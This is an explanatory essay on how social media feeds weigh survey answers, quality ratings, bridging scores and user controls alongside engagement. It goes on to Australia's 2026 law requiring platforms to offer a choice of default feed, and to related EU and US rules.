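Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for Facebook's short videos. In randomly chosen sessions, the app asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta reduces each answer to a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main system's predictions of engagement, so it can learn which patterns of behaviour go with a good rating. The ranking formula then uses the model's score to give videos with a high predicted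 rating a modest boost and to demote the others.

| Tested against survey answers | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched the viewer's interests. Always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong.

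In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings was partly expected, because the system was trained on the same question used to measure success. The rise in engagement was less expected, because the new term could have ranked the most engaging videos lower.

Meta collects only thousands of answers a day, from the minority of people who respond, and reweights them to correct for who was asked and who replied. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Even such weak predictions can be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, actual answers for the top 1% of posts by prediction would average about 0.53 SD better than those for all posts.

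The answers are stated preferences, so they are also proxies. Workshop participants had found that asking "Does this post make you angry?" gave significantly different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Meta's question about interests has a different weakness, because someone trying to give up celebrity gossip might truthfully answer that a gossip video matches their interests very well.

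In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues propose asking people on Meta's platforms another question, whether they intend to come back for similar content. They report that the answers predict next-day return better than other survey measures. This makes the question attractive to a company, but people can also expect to return to something they would rather quit.

### How the weight changes the order

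The puppy post and the provocative remark about cyclists from the earlier example scored 0.30 and 0.65 on predicted likes and replies. Suppose a survey model now predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the puppy post worth their time, and a 25% chance for the remark. If the company gives this prediction a weight of w, the scores are

- puppy post: 0.30 + 0.60w
- remark about cyclists: 0.65 + 0.25w

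| Weight on the survey prediction | Puppy post | Remark about cyclists | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Remark |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.775 | Remark |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tie |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.15 | Puppy |

A company could truthfully announce that it uses surveys and still choose a weight of 0.5, which leaves these two posts in their old order.

Sparse data makes the weight harder to choose. A model with few answers to learn from will keep its predictions close to the average, perhaps 45% for the puppy post and 35% for the remark. The two posts then tie only at a weight of 3.5. A weight that worked for a well-trained model would be too small to change the order here, and a much larger one would also magnify the model's mistakes.

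### Quality ratings

A quality rating describes the post itself, so it is the same for every viewer. Paid raters judge a sample of posts, or a classifier checks for signs of spam, clickbait or nudity. YouTube has used predictions of "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn has predicted whether a post shares knowledge and advice.

Many workshop participants had found that lower-quality posts tended to get more engagement, and that this tendency was strongest for political and health posts. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts and links failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

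Quality ratings work best for faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a headline that misrepresents the article. They are harder to defend where standards differ. A rater may consider a gossip page worthless while its readers enjoy it, and a classifier trained on the rater's labels will demote it for all of them. As with the managers' ratings of furniture sellers, more labels from the same raters would not correct this.

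### Bridging

Bridging favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 40% of each party approve of another. The first has the higher average approval, 45% against 40%. A simple bridging score could instead multiply the two rates, which gives 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

X uses the idea for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to one another's posts. The system gives priority to notes supported by people who usually disagree, and Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated such notes more helpful. A Facebook study of comments in 2020 similarly found higher quality, including less bullying, where the audience was politically mixed.

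Applying bridging to a whole feed has had weaker results. Three of the five alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested used some form of it:

- The first promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. It did not significantly reduce affective polarisation.
- Another promoted the same qualities and also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, without a significant fall in how users rated their experience.
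- The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging. Its effect on polarisation was not significant, and people spent less time on X.

The first two feeds did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not prove that demoting hostile posts made the difference. That explanation is consistent with the Bluesky experiment, in which a feed that limited extreme users showed less outrage. The first two feeds also scored posts on their wording, not on whether opponents approved of them, and a politely worded post can still divide people. A feed that only added reliable news did about as well as the best of the three, at 0.044 SD.

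Bridging can also suppress posts that deserve attention. A complaint from a small religious minority may appeal to neither large party, and a warning about one party's corruption may appeal only to the other. The choice of which groups to bridge determines whose disagreement counts. Stray and colleagues say they aimed to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it, but a bridging score cannot reliably distinguish destructive conflict from necessary conflict.

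### Declared values and user controls

A feed can also rank posts using what each person says they value. A user might give caring a weight of 2 and tradition a weight of 1, and a language model would estimate how strongly each post expresses them. The feed would then add 2 × caring + 1 × tradition to the post's score. Epstein and colleagues had both users' stated values and estimates of the values in posts in their study of X. They found that the ranking ran slightly against users' stated values, so even a small term like this could change what people see.

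Such a term could lower the ranking of news that people want to read but whose values they don't share. A dull post that praises kindness could also outrank a good one that only describes a kind act, and authors would soon learn to exploit this.

Controls let users state more specific preferences. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the topics it has inferred from their activity and lets them change the list. The company first tested it on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore feed in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users can also type in their own topics (Mediaweek, *Instagram unveils game changing algorithm hack for users and brands*). However, choosing a topic doesn't specify a tone, so someone who asks for more politics may get the angriest political posts.

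On Facebook, pressing "Show More" on a video temporarily raises the ranking score of that video and others like it, and pressing "Show Less" lowers it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). Because the change is temporary, people may have to keep pressing the buttons.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users use such controls, although one had raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Defaults matter much more. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts when the counts were visible by default, but 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

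Rarely used controls can improve the feed for everyone if a model learns from them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post and used the predictions in ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. But organised groups can report or dismiss posts to bury them, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

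### Do platforms lose users?

Some of these changes reduce engagement at first and raise it later. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Facebook tested the opposite change by removing many quality terms from some users' feeds. A month later these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

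Companies typically decide whether to launch a change based on tests that run for one or two weeks. In tests that short, YouTube's change would have looked like a failure and Facebook's removal of its quality terms would have looked like a success.

The public evidence on how surveys affect retention is newer. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since reported that every use of its survey model that it tested and deployed improved retention, but did not say by how much. Companies have more reason to publish such successes than failures, so the published evidence probably overstates how much surveys improve retention.

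Time spent on X rose under most of Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds. They argue from this that one cannot assume every platform has already found the best possible trade-off between social benefit and business. A platform that has not can improve its feed without losing anything. Such evidence cannot show what a company would do once those easy gains ran out and a better feed meant losing users.

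Higher retention also does not show that users' lives have improved. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its new emphasis on "meaningful social interactions" with the previous feed, and found no difference in general well-being after six months. Most ranking changes affect broad outcomes like well-being too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Teams therefore ask narrower questions about posts instead, and someone has to decide which questions to ask.

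That choice can be political. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The survey made demoting posts look like the users' decision, although the company had picked the question with the result in mind. A feed based on what users want to see avoids imposing the company's values, but in Milli and colleagues' simulation it also showed people fewer posts from the other political side.

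### Australia's choice of default

Governments have begun to regulate who makes these choices. On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Most of the Act concerns online services' duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but it also provides the legal basis for a government plan called "My Feed, My Way".

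Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), social media platforms must notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 can choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one from the friends and creators they follow. The platform must then respect that choice when they next open the app.

Instagram has had a chronological Following feed since 2022, and Facebook brought back a friends-only tab in the United States and Canada in 2025. Neither is the default, as Malwarebytes' *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* points out, so a person who prefers one may have to select it again on every visit.

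The plan does not make chronological feeds the default, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes it as a move in that direction. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. A platform might therefore be able to rank the followed accounts' posts by engagement. That would preserve the problem Epstein and colleagues measured, because they studied how X selected posts from accounts that users already followed.

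The minister still has to write the detailed rules, including which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty. A company that breaches the duty faces a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, or 5% of its worldwide turnover if that turnover is above about A$2.2 billion. The Act also gives users a right to sue, according to Stan (2026) in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*.

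Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred to leave recommendations off until a user asks for them. Meta's figures on hidden likes show why the choice of default matters, but also its limits, since 65% of people given the new default switched back. A notification that requires an answer would probably have an effect between those of the two defaults, depending on its wording and on what happens to people who dismiss it.

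### European and American rules

Article 27 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. That version does not have to be chronological or the default.

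In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to find and to preserve users' choice. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people to the profiled feed after they chose the non-profiled one. The order is close to what Australia's plan requires.

The European Commission has also used the Act against designs that it considers addictive. In August 2024 it bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Act. TikTok can respond before any final decision. In these cases the Commission considered the formula and the surrounding design together. That makes sense if the design changes what viewing time measures,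 as it does with autoplay.

In the United States, the main laws on feeds are state laws that protect minors. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors feeds personalised with their data unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rule as a whole, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Individual companies could still argue that the feed rule violated their own rights.

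Free-speech protection for a feed depends partly on what the feed optimises. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed that maximises only engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also uses quality ratings. If courts develop this distinction, companies could gain a legal reason to add their own judgements to the formula, which could make their feeds harder for governments to regulate.

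### Objections to a legal default

Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the new Act "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Both objections, reported by ABC News, apply mainly to the duty to prevent harm. For under-18s, that duty covers content promoting hostile ideas about women, so companies will have to judge what counts as hostile. Offering two feeds requires no such judgement, although forcing the recommended feed off for everyone would make some content harder to find for people who want it.

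The other objection is that people may not want the alternative, or benefit from it. Meta and other companies say that users claim to prefer unranked feeds but engage less with them. The 2020 experiments did find that engagement fell, but this is not evidence of harm if some of that use was unwanted. A bigger problem for supporters of the law is that the chronological feed in those experiments contained more untrustworthy content, and that switching ranking off did not detectably change political attitudes, either in the experiments or on X.

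A feed of followed accounts may also reflect the recommended feed's influence, since people keep the accounts they discovered there. New users who choose the followed-accounts feed from the start would avoid this, but would have to find accounts some other way. There is better evidence for a modest benefit to people who already know they want such a feed. They would no longer have to resist the recommended feed every time they opened the app, much like the participants who set binding limits on their screen time.

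If many Australians opt out, people may also change what they post, because politicians have less to gain from provoking replies when most of their followers see every post. Researchers could test this if platforms sent the notifications to different towns in random order.
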